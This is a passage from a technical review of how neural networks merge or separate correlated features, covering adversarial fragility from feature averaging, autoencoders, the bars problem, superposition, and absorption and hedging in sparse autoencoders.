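which is the class sum with one extra copy of $\mu_j$. Without noise, an input at the centre of cluster $j$ gives a score of $2d$ for the correct cluster, $d$ for the others in its class, and 0 for the rest. The network names every cluster correctly and has almost no training error, yet most of each unit's weight comes from the shared sum. With ten clusters, a move of about 28 is enough for a wrong answer, and this distance again shrinks as the number of clusters grows. The theorem on finer labels therefore depends on where gradient descent leads from small initial weights, just as the theorem on averaging does.

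Adversarial training, which shows the network attacked inputs during training, is another way to separate the features. Li and colleagues tried it on the synthetic data with the two class labels. The units moved towards single features, but less cleanly than with cluster labels, and the network was slightly less robust. The best training attacks had a radius of 40, almost exactly half the distance between two centres. An attack of that size can defeat any averaging unit, so the network must learn a different solution to keep its training error low.

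### Fragility without exact averages

The same attack appeared earlier in a theorem stated without reference to averaging. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained, and with nearly perpendicular training examples in place of clusters. They rely on a known result that once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing with further training, while their direction settles at a candidate solution to the maximum-margin problem. That problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. The candidate meets the usual first-order conditions for a minimum, but it may not be the best solution.

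A rough calculation shows why keeping weights small favours merging. One averaging unit can give all five centres in a class a score of 1. Five separate units without biases can do the same, but the sum of their squared weights is $\sqrt5$ (about 2.2) times as large. Large margins in this sense are measured relative to the size of the weights, and they don't imply that inputs lie far from the boundary between the two answers.

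Vardi and colleagues prove that every such candidate is fragile if the two labels are reasonably balanced. The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the training inputs with each multiplied by its label. Adding or subtracting it changes the answer for every training example, and this works on every network that training could converge to, whatever its width or initial weights. This matches the known observations that a single adversarial perturbation can fool a network on many inputs and that one made for one network often fools another.

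The theorem covers only small datasets, with at most about a third as many examples as input dimensions, even when the examples are exactly perpendicular. In experiments, the same perturbation changed the answers for almost all the examples in much larger datasets. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed this limit by assuming clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. Their result covers new test inputs and shows that the training that makes networks fragile also prevents harmful overfitting, even in networks with far more weights than examples.

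These theorems apply to any initial weights from which training reaches a low enough error, while exact averaging seems to need small initial weights. A network can therefore be fragile without having units close to the class average, so finding no such units in a fragile network doesn't rule out the more general mechanism, in which many small changes add up at the output. The averaging theorem also describes the weights after a finite time, whereas convergence to a maximum-margin candidate can be extremely slow.

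### A unit that favours the nearest feature

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured the averaging result before Li and colleagues proved it, and they also proposed a remedy that keeps the coarse labels. They replace the ReLU with a polynomial version,

$$\frac{[\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)]^p}{\lVert w\rVert^{p-1}} .$$

For inputs of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between input and weights. With $p=1$ it is the ordinary ReLU, and early in training every cluster that activates a unit pulls equally hard on its direction. With $p=3$, the pull is proportional to the squared cosine. If a unit starts with cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 to two centres, the nearer one pulls 1.44 times as hard. This widens the gap between the cosines, so the unit tends to end up aligned with a single centre.

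Raising responses to a power also suppresses small ones, as the bias did in the earlier table. After the attack of length 17.5, a separate detector for the correct feature has a cubed response of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, while the five detectors for the wrong class together contribute $5\times0.1^3$, or 0.005. The shortest attack that produces a wrong answer again has a length of about 39.

Min and Vidal (2024) proved the preference for single centres only for the early phase of training, on data consisting of the exact centres. They conjectured the rest and supported it with experiments on 10 and 20 clusters. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that gradient flow on a network with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier for this kind of clustered data. Training uses no attacked inputs or cluster labels, so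 coarse labels alone don't make fragility unavoidable.

The evidence from real images is harder to interpret. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and attacked them with perturbations of limited length. The accuracies below are for networks trained to name the digit.

| Power $p$ | Original images | Perturbations up to length 1 | Perturbations up to length 2 |
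|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ReLU) | 98.1% | 30.1% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 64.0% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 72.6% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 77.5% | 23.9% |

The improvement is large and barely reduces ordinary accuracy. But these networks already had a separate label for each digit, so the new activation didn't have to separate digits that shared a label. In another test, which is much closer to the theory, networks learned only whether a digit was odd or even. The polynomial ReLU again made them more robust, but the units did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal suggest that the gain came from more varied hidden activity, which they measured with an approximate count of the independent directions in the representation. More varied activity is compatible with less merging, but it doesn't show that the units detect separate features.

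### From clusters to photographs

Li and colleagues also looked for averaging in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They combined the first five classes under one label and the other five under another. They took a ResNet18, a standard deep image network, already trained on CIFAR-10, and replaced its last layer with a small ReLU network like the one in the theorem. They defined the "feature" for each original class as the average activity its images produced just below the new layers. After training with two labels, the weights had similar cosines with all five features in their combined class. After training with the original ten labels, they lined up mostly with one feature each.

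The ResNet18 was probably trained on all ten labels, which would have pushed it to separate the ten classes before this test began. The test therefore shows that a new classifier can merge features that are already separate in its input. It doesn't show that a deep network trained on the two coarse labels from the start would fail to separate them, or that it would merge smaller features such as wheels and windows.

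The cosines for the two-label network also have a weakness, because Li and colleagues calculated them from weights averaged over several units. They divided the network's 15 positive units into five groups of three and averaged the weights within each group. If the three units in a group had each specialised in a different class, their average would still look like a mixture. A second version, which used image representations from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, had five groups of 100 positive units, so even perfectly specialised units could produce an almost even average. The cosines of the individual units would show whether each one had specialised. The synthetic experiment avoids the problem because it had only one unit per group.

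To compare robustness, Li and colleagues trained complete ResNet18 networks from scratch with either two labels or ten. The two labels were odd and even on MNIST, and the same combined classes as before on CIFAR-10. To make the answers comparable, they added up the ten-label network's outputs within each of the two classes. They then used a standard attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the error, while staying within a fixed distance of the original. As that distance increased, the ten-label networks were more accurate than the two-label networks on both image collections and on the synthetic data. The same was true when the attack limited the largest change to any one pixel instead of the total distance.

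This is good evidence that more detailed labels can help, but weaker evidence that they help by undoing feature averaging, because the experiment didn't measure what the hidden units of these deeper networks had learned. Ten labels also provide more information per example than two, which could help in other ways. A useful control would split each of the two classes into five random groups, so that the network still had ten labels but they didn't correspond to features.

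The assumption that features are perpendicular also limits the theory. Frei and colleagues' theorem allows some overlap, but with ten clusters its condition keeps the cosine between any two centres below about 0.01. The largest cosine in the corresponding synthetic test by Li and colleagues was 0.009. Li and colleagues also found that CLIP representations of CIFAR-10 images were much more alike within a class than between classes, which makes the cluster picture plausible for later layers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also starts from roughly clustered representations in pretrained networks, and uses them to obtain guarantees of robustness. But a robust radius in a representation is not the same as one in pixels, because the earlier layers can turn a tiny change in the image into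 a large change in the representation.

Averaging might be harder for training to undo when features overlap more. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) studies a different problem, in which a network has to recover several directions that determine a target. It proves that the average of these directions changes from a saddle, which training can leave, to a minimum once the overlap between the directions exceeds a threshold. In the paper's simulations, training with the same kind of error measure recovered all the directions when they were nearly perpendicular and failed when they overlapped too much. The inputs and the error measure differ from those in the averaging theorem, so the threshold can't be applied to image classifiers.

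### Other reasons why networks are easy to fool

Ilyas and colleagues explained this vulnerability differently in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that images contain patterns that predict the label well but are easily disturbed, and that people often can't recognise these patterns. A network that uses them will be accurate on ordinary images but vulnerable to attack. Li and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible, because a class average is a predictive but fragile feature. But the explanations lead to different remedies. Separate detectors should help if the individual features are robust and only their average is fragile. If some individual features are fragile, a network could detect each one separately and still be easy to fool.

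The results in the MNIST table give some reason to think that coarse labels are not the main cause in practice. An ordinary ReLU network trained with a label for every digit fell from 98.1% to 30.1% accuracy under perturbations of length 1. The network may have averaged unlabelled features within each digit, such as different ways of writing a 7, but almost any class can be divided further, so supporting this explanation would require evidence about which features the network merged.

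Networks can also be fragile without having learned anything. Vardi and colleagues cite several proofs that small adversarial perturbations exist for networks with random weights, which have no learned features to average. A common explanation is that these networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so many tiny effects can add up. The averaging network is fragile for a similar reason, and averaging may be just one of several ways training produces this kind of network.

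The mixtures in real networks may also come from superposition, the storage of unrelated features in the same neurons. Li and colleagues cite Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), who listed the concepts that individual CLIP neurons respond to and used the combinations to design misleading pictures. For one generated image of a cat, with elephants in the background and a sign in the foreground, CLIP gave "dog" a probability of 65% and "cat" 35%. This shows that someone can exploit a neuron's mixed responses, but the concepts in these neurons were unrelated, not merged by a shared label.

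Studies that use labelled object parts are closer to the example of wheels and windows. Li and colleagues cite two, by Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) and Xiao Li and colleagues (2024), in which networks that learned to recognise an object's parts before classifying the object were more robust to attack. The part labels specify which features to separate during training, as the cluster labels do in the theorem. They also mark where the object is, so some of the added robustness may come from ignoring the background.

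## Do networks trained without labels separate correlated features?

Part labels separate features because a person has already decided what the parts are. Training without labels removes that help, but it also removes one of the two causes of merging, because features can no longer share a label. Having to reproduce the input also seems to favour separation, but doesn't require it. An autoencoder has to reproduce both wheels and windows, whereas a classifier can ignore the difference between them once it has recognised a car. But the autoencoder can reproduce every input perfectly even if all its hidden units respond to mixtures of features.

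### Linear autoencoders

The simplest autoencoder has no nonlinearity. An encoder matrix $W_1$ turns the input $x$ into $k$ hidden activities, and a decoder matrix $W_2$ turns these into a reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - W_2 W_1 x\rVert^2 .$$

For any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $M$, replacing $W_1$ with $M W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 M^{-1}$ leaves every reconstruction unchanged, because the two changes cancel. But each hidden unit then responds to a different mixture of inputs. For example, a network with two hidden units could take as inputs A and B from the earlier regression, which have a correlation of 0.8. Units that output A and B reproduce the input exactly, but so do units that output $2A + B$ and $A + 2B$, so minimizing the error does not favor the first pair.

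A linear autoencoder with fewer hidden units than inputs does best by keeping the directions along which the data vary most, called the leading principal components. Training determines the subspace that these directions span, but not which combination of them each unit computes. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) studied how to make each unit compute a single component. Penalizing all the weights equally doesn't achieve this, because every rotation of the hidden layer remains equally good. Penalizing each unit by a different amount does, but only slowly, and more slowly as units are added. The training error barely shows this slow progress because it is already low long before the units settle.

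Principal components don't separate correlated features, though. The principal components of A and B are their sum and difference, so a network that recovered them exactly would have two units that each mix A and B.

A later layer can undo such mixing, as with the mixed wheel and window units. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that rotating the hidden layer in any way does not change the outputs of a linear probe on the whole layer if the probe's weights rotate too. This is not guaranteed for a probe on a single unit. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that individual units represent individual features.

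Other methods use more than variances and correlations. Independent component analysis looks for statistically independent outputs, so it can often separate features that principal component analysis can't. *σ-PCA* (2023) explains that components with equal variance are one such case, because variance alone can't determine their directions. But independent outputs are also uncorrelated, so an exact solution can't return A and B when their correlation is 0.8. The method separates independent features that happen to be mixed, which is a different problem from separating features that really do occur together.

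Non-negative factorisation can separate features that are not independent. It describes each input as a sum of parts, where neither the parts nor their amounts can be negative. If even one photograph contains wheels but no windows, no part that includes windows can contribute to it, because nothing could subtract the windows. An exact reconstruction therefore needs a part with wheels alone. Likewise, one photograph of windows alone requires a part with windows alone. This holds however strongly wheels and windows are correlated in other photographs. If the method allows small errors, a few such photographs may not be enough to separate them.

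*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) studies linear autoencoders that must reproduce their input perfectly with non-negative activity and as little energy as possible. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each unit to depend on at most one source. These conditions apply to any dataset, including those with correlated sources. The paper also notes that ReLU units and penalties on large weights are common machine learning counterparts of the non-negativity and energy constraints.

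### The bars problem

The bars problem, which Peter Földiák introduced in 1990, is a standard test of whether a network finds individual features. Each image is a square grid of pixels, and each bar fills one row or one column. *An objective function for self-limiting neural plasticity rules* (Echeveste and Gros, 2015) uses a version in which every bar appears independently with probability $1/L$ in an $L \times L$ grid. An 8 × 8 grid has 16 possible bars, so an image contains two on average. A pixel where a row and a column cross is no brighter than the rest of either bar, so the image is not the sum of its bars. A network solves the problem if it ends up with one unit for each bar.

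Principal component analysis fails to separate the bars here, even though they are independent. The bars are equally long and equally common, so the covariance gives no basis for choosing a single bar over a mixture of several.

Echeveste and Gros trained a single neuron with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the weights from inputs that are active when the neuron is active. Their rule reverses when the activity becomes too large, which stops the weights from growing indefinitely. With Gaussian inputs, the neuron learned the first principal component. With images of bars, it usually learned to respond to a single bar or a single pixel, because the rule is sensitive to more than the covariance. They then trained it only on images that each contained one random row and one random column. The neuron never received a bar alone, but it still learned single bars because each row appeared with every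 column in turn.

Training several neurons adds a problem, because they could all learn the same bar. One remedy is competition, in which active neurons inhibit the others. Gros and Kaczor (2009), in *Semantic learning in autonomously active recurrent neural networks*, report that a network whose groups of neurons compete to be active separated the bars without supervision. The network learned only when the image changed which group became active.

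Competition can also be too strong. In a winner-take-all network, the single active unit has to account for the whole image. Sixteen units are enough for the individual bars but not for the 120 possible pairs. *A probabilistic model for learning in cortical microcircuit motifs* (Legenstein, Jonke and colleagues, 2018) analyses a softer form of inhibition, based on measurements of the cortex, that lets several units respond at once. In this model, each active unit stands for a hidden cause, and a pixel is likely to be on if at least one active cause includes it. A row unit and a column unit can therefore both be active without the model predicting an extra-bright pixel where the bars cross.

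### When the bars are correlated

In these versions of the bars problem, each bar has random partners. Mikulasch, Rudelt and Priesemann (2020), in *Local dendritic balance enables learning of efficient representations*, gave each bar a preferred partner and compared two learning rules in simulated networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses. Let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$, $z_j$ the recent activity of unit $j$, and $F_{ji}$ the weight from the pixel to the unit. The Hebbian-like rule is

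$$\Delta F_{ji} \propto z_j\,(x_i - F_{ji} z_j).$$

The error-driven rule is

$$\Delta F_{ji} \propto z_j\Big(x_i - \sum_k D_{ik} z_k\Big),$$

where $D_{ik}$ is the weight that a linear decoder gives unit $k$ when it reconstructs pixel $i$. The first rule subtracts only what unit $j$ itself predicts, while the second subtracts what all the units predict together. The two agree if only one unit is active at a time, and nearly agree if the units' activities are uncorrelated.

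Suppose bar B is present in 80% of the images that contain bar A. Unit A has an activity of 1 when bar A is present and 0 otherwise, and unit B does the same for bar B. Consider a pixel that lies on bar B only, and call its weight onto unit A $F$. Under the Hebbian-like rule, this weight changes only when bar A is present, and its average change is then proportional to

$$0.8\,(1 - F) + 0.2\,(0 - F) = 0.8 - F .$$

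The weight settles at 0.8, so unit A has learned most of bar B.

Under the error-driven rule, if unit B already predicts the pixel correctly, the remaining error is $1 - 1 = 0$ when both bars are present and also 0 when bar A appears alone, so a weight of 0 from the pixel onto unit A stays at 0. If that weight started at 0.3, the units would together predict 0.3 too much in both cases, and the rule would reduce the weight. This is an example of explaining away, where there is less reason to invoke a second cause once one cause accounts for an observation.

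The error-driven rule is the same as the earlier regression, with the two units as inputs and the pixel as the target. If both bars are equally common and both weights start at zero, the sum of the weights is again learned nine times as fast as their difference. The weight onto unit A therefore rises to about 0.34 before it falls back to 0. So explaining away can let the features merge temporarily before it separates them. If there is no unit B, the prediction comes from unit A alone, and the weight settles at 0.8 under this rule too.

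These calculations hold each unit's response fixed, but in a real network the responses depend on the weights. Once unit A has a weight of 0.8 from bar B, it may also respond when bar B appears alone, which strengthens the merger. Mikulasch and colleagues describe this kind of collapse in their Hebbian networks, where neurons that initially represented one bar gradually came to represent its partner too.

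Their experiment used 16 neurons and 8 × 8 images, each containing two of the 16 possible bars. With probability $p$, the two bars were mirror images across the diagonal from top left to bottom right, such as the third row and the third column. Otherwise, both were chosen at random, so at $p = 0.8$ a bar appeared with its mirror image slightly more than 80% of the time. They trained 50 networks for each rule and value of $p$, then measured the decoder loss, which is the average squared error of the best linear reconstruction from the neurons' activity.

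With the Hebbian-like rule, the loss rose with the correlation until about $p = 0.8$ and then fell. With the error-driven rule, the loss was lower at every correlation strength, and the neurons consistently learned single bars.

Mikulasch and colleagues explain that reconstruction error fell above $p = 0.8$ because the pairs had become so common that merged detectors suited the images. The fall doesn't mean that the Hebbian networks began to separate the bars again. At $p = 1$ there would be only eight different images, and a network with one unit for each pair could reconstruct all of them. Low reconstruction error is therefore the weakest evidence of separation when the correlation is strongest. The error-driven rule couldn't reliably separate the partners at $p = 1$ either, because no image would show one without the other.

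The two rules performed equally well on handwritten digits. The networks had nine neurons for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and rarely used more than one or two to encode an image, so there was little left for other neurons to encode. On small patches of natural scenes, the Hebbian networks consistently needed about twice as many neurons to match the error-driven ones. This suggests that correlated activity is a practical problem outside the bars task. However, nobody knows the true features of a natural scene, so we can't tell from the loss whether either network separated them.

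### Correlated features when space is short

Elhage and colleagues trained a nonlinear autoencoder with fewer hidden dimensions than features:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

Rotating $h$ leaves the output unchanged, as in a linear autoencoder, so the question here is whether each feature has its own direction rather than its own unit.

The network sometimes gave correlated features perpendicular directions and sometimes collapsed them into their sum. When it had too little room for perpendicular directions but enough to keep the pair apart, it placed them side by side, so that each partially activated the other's output. Opposite directions would be worse for features that appear together, because a photograph with equal amounts of wheel and window would produce no hidden activity.

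In the clearest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues used three pairs of features in two dimensions. The two features in each pair were again always active together, but their strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues varied the density, which is the share of inputs in which a given pair was active. The table gives their approximate results, along with the correlation within each pair, calculated from how they generated the data.

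| Density | What happened to the pairs | Correlation within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | All six features kept separate directions, with partners side by side | About 0.75 |
| 5% to 15% | One pair collapsed | 0.74 to 0.72 |
| 15% to 20% | Two pairs collapsed | 0.72 to 0.71 |
| 25% to 50% | All three pairs collapsed | 0.69 to 0.60 |
| Above 50% | The solution was closest to principal component analysis | Below 0.60 |

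More pairs collapsed as the correlation within them fell, so stronger correlation can't explain the collapse. But the chance that different pairs were active at the same time increased. If that seldom happens, directions from different pairs can overlap without causing many errors, which leaves room to represent the two features in each pair separately. When all the pairs are often active together, the overlaps cause frequent errors, and the network reduces them by no longer representing the differences within pairs.

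A larger network showed the same pattern. It had ten hidden dimensions for two sets of ten features. Features in the same set were always active together, while features from different sets were only sometimes active together. The ten features within each set had nearly perpendicular directions, so almost all the overlap was between features from different sets.

The simple pairing in these experiments differs from the correlations in real data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder to reproduce which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. Each word served as a known feature, and the words were correlated as they are in ordinary writing.

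With only 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but a penalty on large weights restored them. The penalty favours shared directions because they reduce the sum of the squared weights. This sum is about $d$ when each of $d$ words has its own full-length direction, but only $m$ when all the words are projected onto $m$ shared directions. Projecting onto shared directions reconstructs the text well if most of the variation lies along them.

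A smaller experiment showed the effect of capacity more directly. It used twelve features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in the same circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove much of the interference. With twelve, the circle disappeared and each feature had a direction perpendicular to all the others.

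However, a network can keep features separate even when their directions overlap. In one of the text networks, none of the twelve month words had a direction perpendicular to the others, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98, accounting for 98% of their variance. The network came closer to merging the words associated with the Beatles. It reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an $R^2$ above 0.5 in ordinary passages, but the $R^2$ was near zero when one of these words was the only word in the input.

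The network fails this word version of the bicycle test because it reconstructs "Beatles" largely from the words around it. That works as long as the usual words are there, but Prieto and colleagues note that it becomes unreliable when the correlations in new text differ from those in the training text. The network still distinguished the words to some extent, since the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive when the related words appeared without "Beatles".

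These arrangements seem to depend more on the data than on chance differences between training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten networks for each pattern of correlation and measured how consistently they gave similar directions to the same classes. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the average agreement was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.26 for paired correlations and 0.88 for correlations across all the classes. Agreement between networks is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the individual features, since they may have learned the same correlations.

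Larger language models, which learn to predict text without human labels, have similar clusters and a similar circle of months. But Prieto and colleagues show that circles can also arise without co-occurrence. A network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, arranged the numbers in a circle that was useful for the calculation. No two numbers had appeared together more often than others. Linear probes recovered a map from another network, which was trained to judge the relative positions of 1,000 American cities. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends interpreting such shapes alongside the training objective and the data. The circle of months in a language model could reflect co-occurrence, calculation with dates, or both.

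### Which ingredients separate features

Both kinds of network in the correlated bars experiment had competition, so comparing them helps to distinguish competition from explaining away. Mikulasch and colleagues point out that any network with their more detailed inhibition has an equivalent with ordinary inhibition. The improvement therefore came from using information about the other neurons during learning, not from a better way of choosing which neurons fired.

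Competition still matters when learning is Hebbian. Mikulasch and colleagues delayed the inhibitory signals between neurons in networks of 200 neurons trained on natural scenes. With delays longer than 0.3 milliseconds, all the neurons in the Hebbian networks learned the same weights. Neurons with similar weights fired together before they could inhibit one another, and the Hebbian rule then made their weights even more similar. The error-driven networks also got worse with longer delays, but they still learned distinct features.

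Explaining away can't be sufficient either. The error-driven rule comes from gradient descent on the reconstruction error, so a linear autoencoder trained by gradient descent has the same kind of error term, yet its units can still respond to arbitrary mixtures. In the spiking networks, by contrast, a neuron's activity can't be negative, so one unit can't cancel another's contribution as a rotated linear code requires. This suggests that the networks need both explaining away and a constraint that ties features to units. The Hebbian failures are also limited evidence about machine learning, because gradient descent normally supplies the full error there.

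A network can separate correlated features only if it has enough capacity, because explaining away requires another unit or direction. A linear autoencoder with two units has enough capacity to separate two features, but it can still mix them.

Sparsity can help or hurt separation, depending on whether the inputs or the hidden activity is sparse. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, sparse inputs allowed correlated features to keep separate directions. Favoring sparse hidden activity can instead encourage merging, because one unit can replace two that would have been active together. Mikulasch and colleagues avoided this incentive by adjusting every neuron's threshold to keep its average firing rate fixed, so merging two bars couldn't reduce the total activity. A sparse autoencoder has no such safeguard if it simply penalizes activity.

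## Do sparse autoencoders recover separate features?

A sparse autoencoder is an autoencoder trained on the activity of another network, usually one layer of a language model. Researchers call its hidden units latents and hope that each one stands for a single feature. Because it is an unsupervised network built to separate features, researchers can use it to test whether a suitable training objective can prevent merging. It is also a standard tool for finding features in language models, so if its own training merges features, researchers may wrongly conclude that the language model merged them.

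For an activity pattern $a$, the autoencoder computes latent activities $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training usually keeps these columns at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by pairing tiny activities with very long columns. Some newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each input, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch.

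### When a pair is cheaper than its parts

Suppose wheels and windows have perpendicular directions of length 1 in the layer, and an input contains both at strength 1. Two separate latents can reconstruct this input perfectly, and so can a single latent that points halfway between the two directions. The two latents each have an activity of 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. The single latent has an activity of $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$.

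But the pair latent takes up a place that could go to another feature. Suppose the autoencoder has three latents, and street signs occasionally appear on their own. If it uses its latents for wheels alone, windows alone and the pair, it can't represent street signs. Each street sign then adds a reconstruction error of 1 instead of a penalty of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the pair in 20% of inputs, the pair latent lowers the average loss by about 0.012. Ignoring the signs raises it by 0.9 times their frequency, so the loss is lower without a street sign latent if signs appear in fewer than 1.3% of inputs.

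*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this incentive, which Demian Till had pointed out, on inputs that each combined one of two colours with one of two shapes. A small network first compressed these inputs into two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. The sparse autoencoders trained on this compressed activity mostly learned the four colour-and-shape pairs. When the colour and shape in an input always had equal strength, only one of five autoencoders found any true features. When the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned the pairs more cleanly.

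The problem persisted when 75% of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. More of the autoencoders then found the true features, but not reliably. This weakens the objection that the pairs were the real features of the original data, in which every input was a pair.

The penalty alone probably can't explain those remaining failures. If all strengths are 1, the penalty with pair latents is $1.41\lambda$ for every input, including a lone colour, which activates two latents at 0.71 each. With separate latents, the penalty is $2\lambda$ for a pair and $\lambda$ for a single feature, so the average is lower than with pair latents once more than about 59% of inputs contain a single feature. At 75%, it is $1.25\lambda$. An autoencoder that still learned pairs had probably converged to a solution that wasn't the best available.

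Penalising latents for having similar directions didn't help either, because the four pair directions are the four true ones rotated by 45 degrees, so they are exactly as far apart. This two-by-two case also favours pairs unusually strongly, because it has as many pairs as features. Ten colours and ten shapes would make 100 pairs but only 20 features, and the experimenters expected autoencoders to find the true features when each pair is rare.

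### Absorption

If one feature never appears without the other, an autoencoder can have a latent for the pair without needing an extra latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *A is for Absorption*, using four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each.

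They then made feature 1 appear only together with feature 0, still in 5% of inputs. The latents for features 2 and 3 still matched those features individually, but the direction of latent 1 became the sum of features 0 and 1, and latent 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present.

| Input | Separate latents 0 and 1 | Latents after absorption | Penalty, separate | Penalty, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
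| Feature 0 alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| Features 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, but the absorbed one always has a lower loss. Latent 1 still responds only to inputs with feature 1, so someone who looks only at when it is active would not see that its output direction combines both features. Latent 0 is also misleading, because it looks like a detector for feature 0 but has an exception that is hard to guess.

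Words provide many such hierarchies. For example, the word "short" always comes with the feature "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, using sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already trained on it. They gave the model prompts that asked for a word's first letter, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activity at the word. They compared each probe with the latent that best matched it. No autoencoder's latents detected first letters as well as the probes did.

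In one autoencoder, a latent responded to most words starting with S but not to "short", which activated a second latent specific to that word. The second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the second latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". This effect was no longer significant after the experimenters removed the probe's direction from the latent.

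Their absorption rate is the share of such cases among the words that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts if all the main latents for its letter are inactive and one other latent, slightly aligned with the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including ones trained on two other language models, and was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. The rate probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases where the main latent activates weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature.

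### Hedging

Using fewer latents reduces absorption but causes another problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this in *Feature Hedging* with a single latent and two perpendicular features. They varied how often feature 2 appeared with and without feature 1, which was present in 25% of inputs.

| Relation between the features | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learned |
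|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, if the penalty was low |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

Mixing the two features gives a lower reconstruction error than the ideal latent, which would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. Similarly, representing the sum of two correlated inputs lowers the error in a narrow linear network. Leaving aside the ReLU, the best single latent points along the first principal component. In the hierarchical case, the features have variances of 0.1875 and 0.0475 and a covariance of 0.0375. The first principal component then contains a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, and the error is about 20% lower than with feature 1 alone. The trained latent had almost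 exactly this ratio. When the features are independent, their covariance is zero and mixing them doesn't lower the error.

A stronger sparsity penalty helped separate the features only when they were positively correlated but could each appear alone. In that case, a latent for feature 1 that mixes in feature 2 also responds when feature 2 appears alone, which adds to the penalty. In the hierarchical case, feature 2 never appears without feature 1, so the mixed latent responds no more often than one that represents only feature 1.

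Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and needs only correlated features and too few latents. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and needs features that form a hierarchy, but it happens even if every feature has a latent. When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder two latents, it learned the features separately whether their correlation was positive or negative, so correlation alone wasn't enough to merge them in this experiment.

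Hedging is harder to measure in a language model because nobody knows the model's true features. One way to measure it is to add 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continue training it and an unextended copy on the same text. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that part. The hedging degree is the average change in the old latents along the directions of the new ones, minus the change along random directions.

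On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it didn't reach zero even with 65,536. In one example, the new latent responded to web-page code that loads style sheets. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. This looks like the expected hierarchy, but because the real features are unknown, we can't confirm from the hedging degree that any particular change corrected an error.

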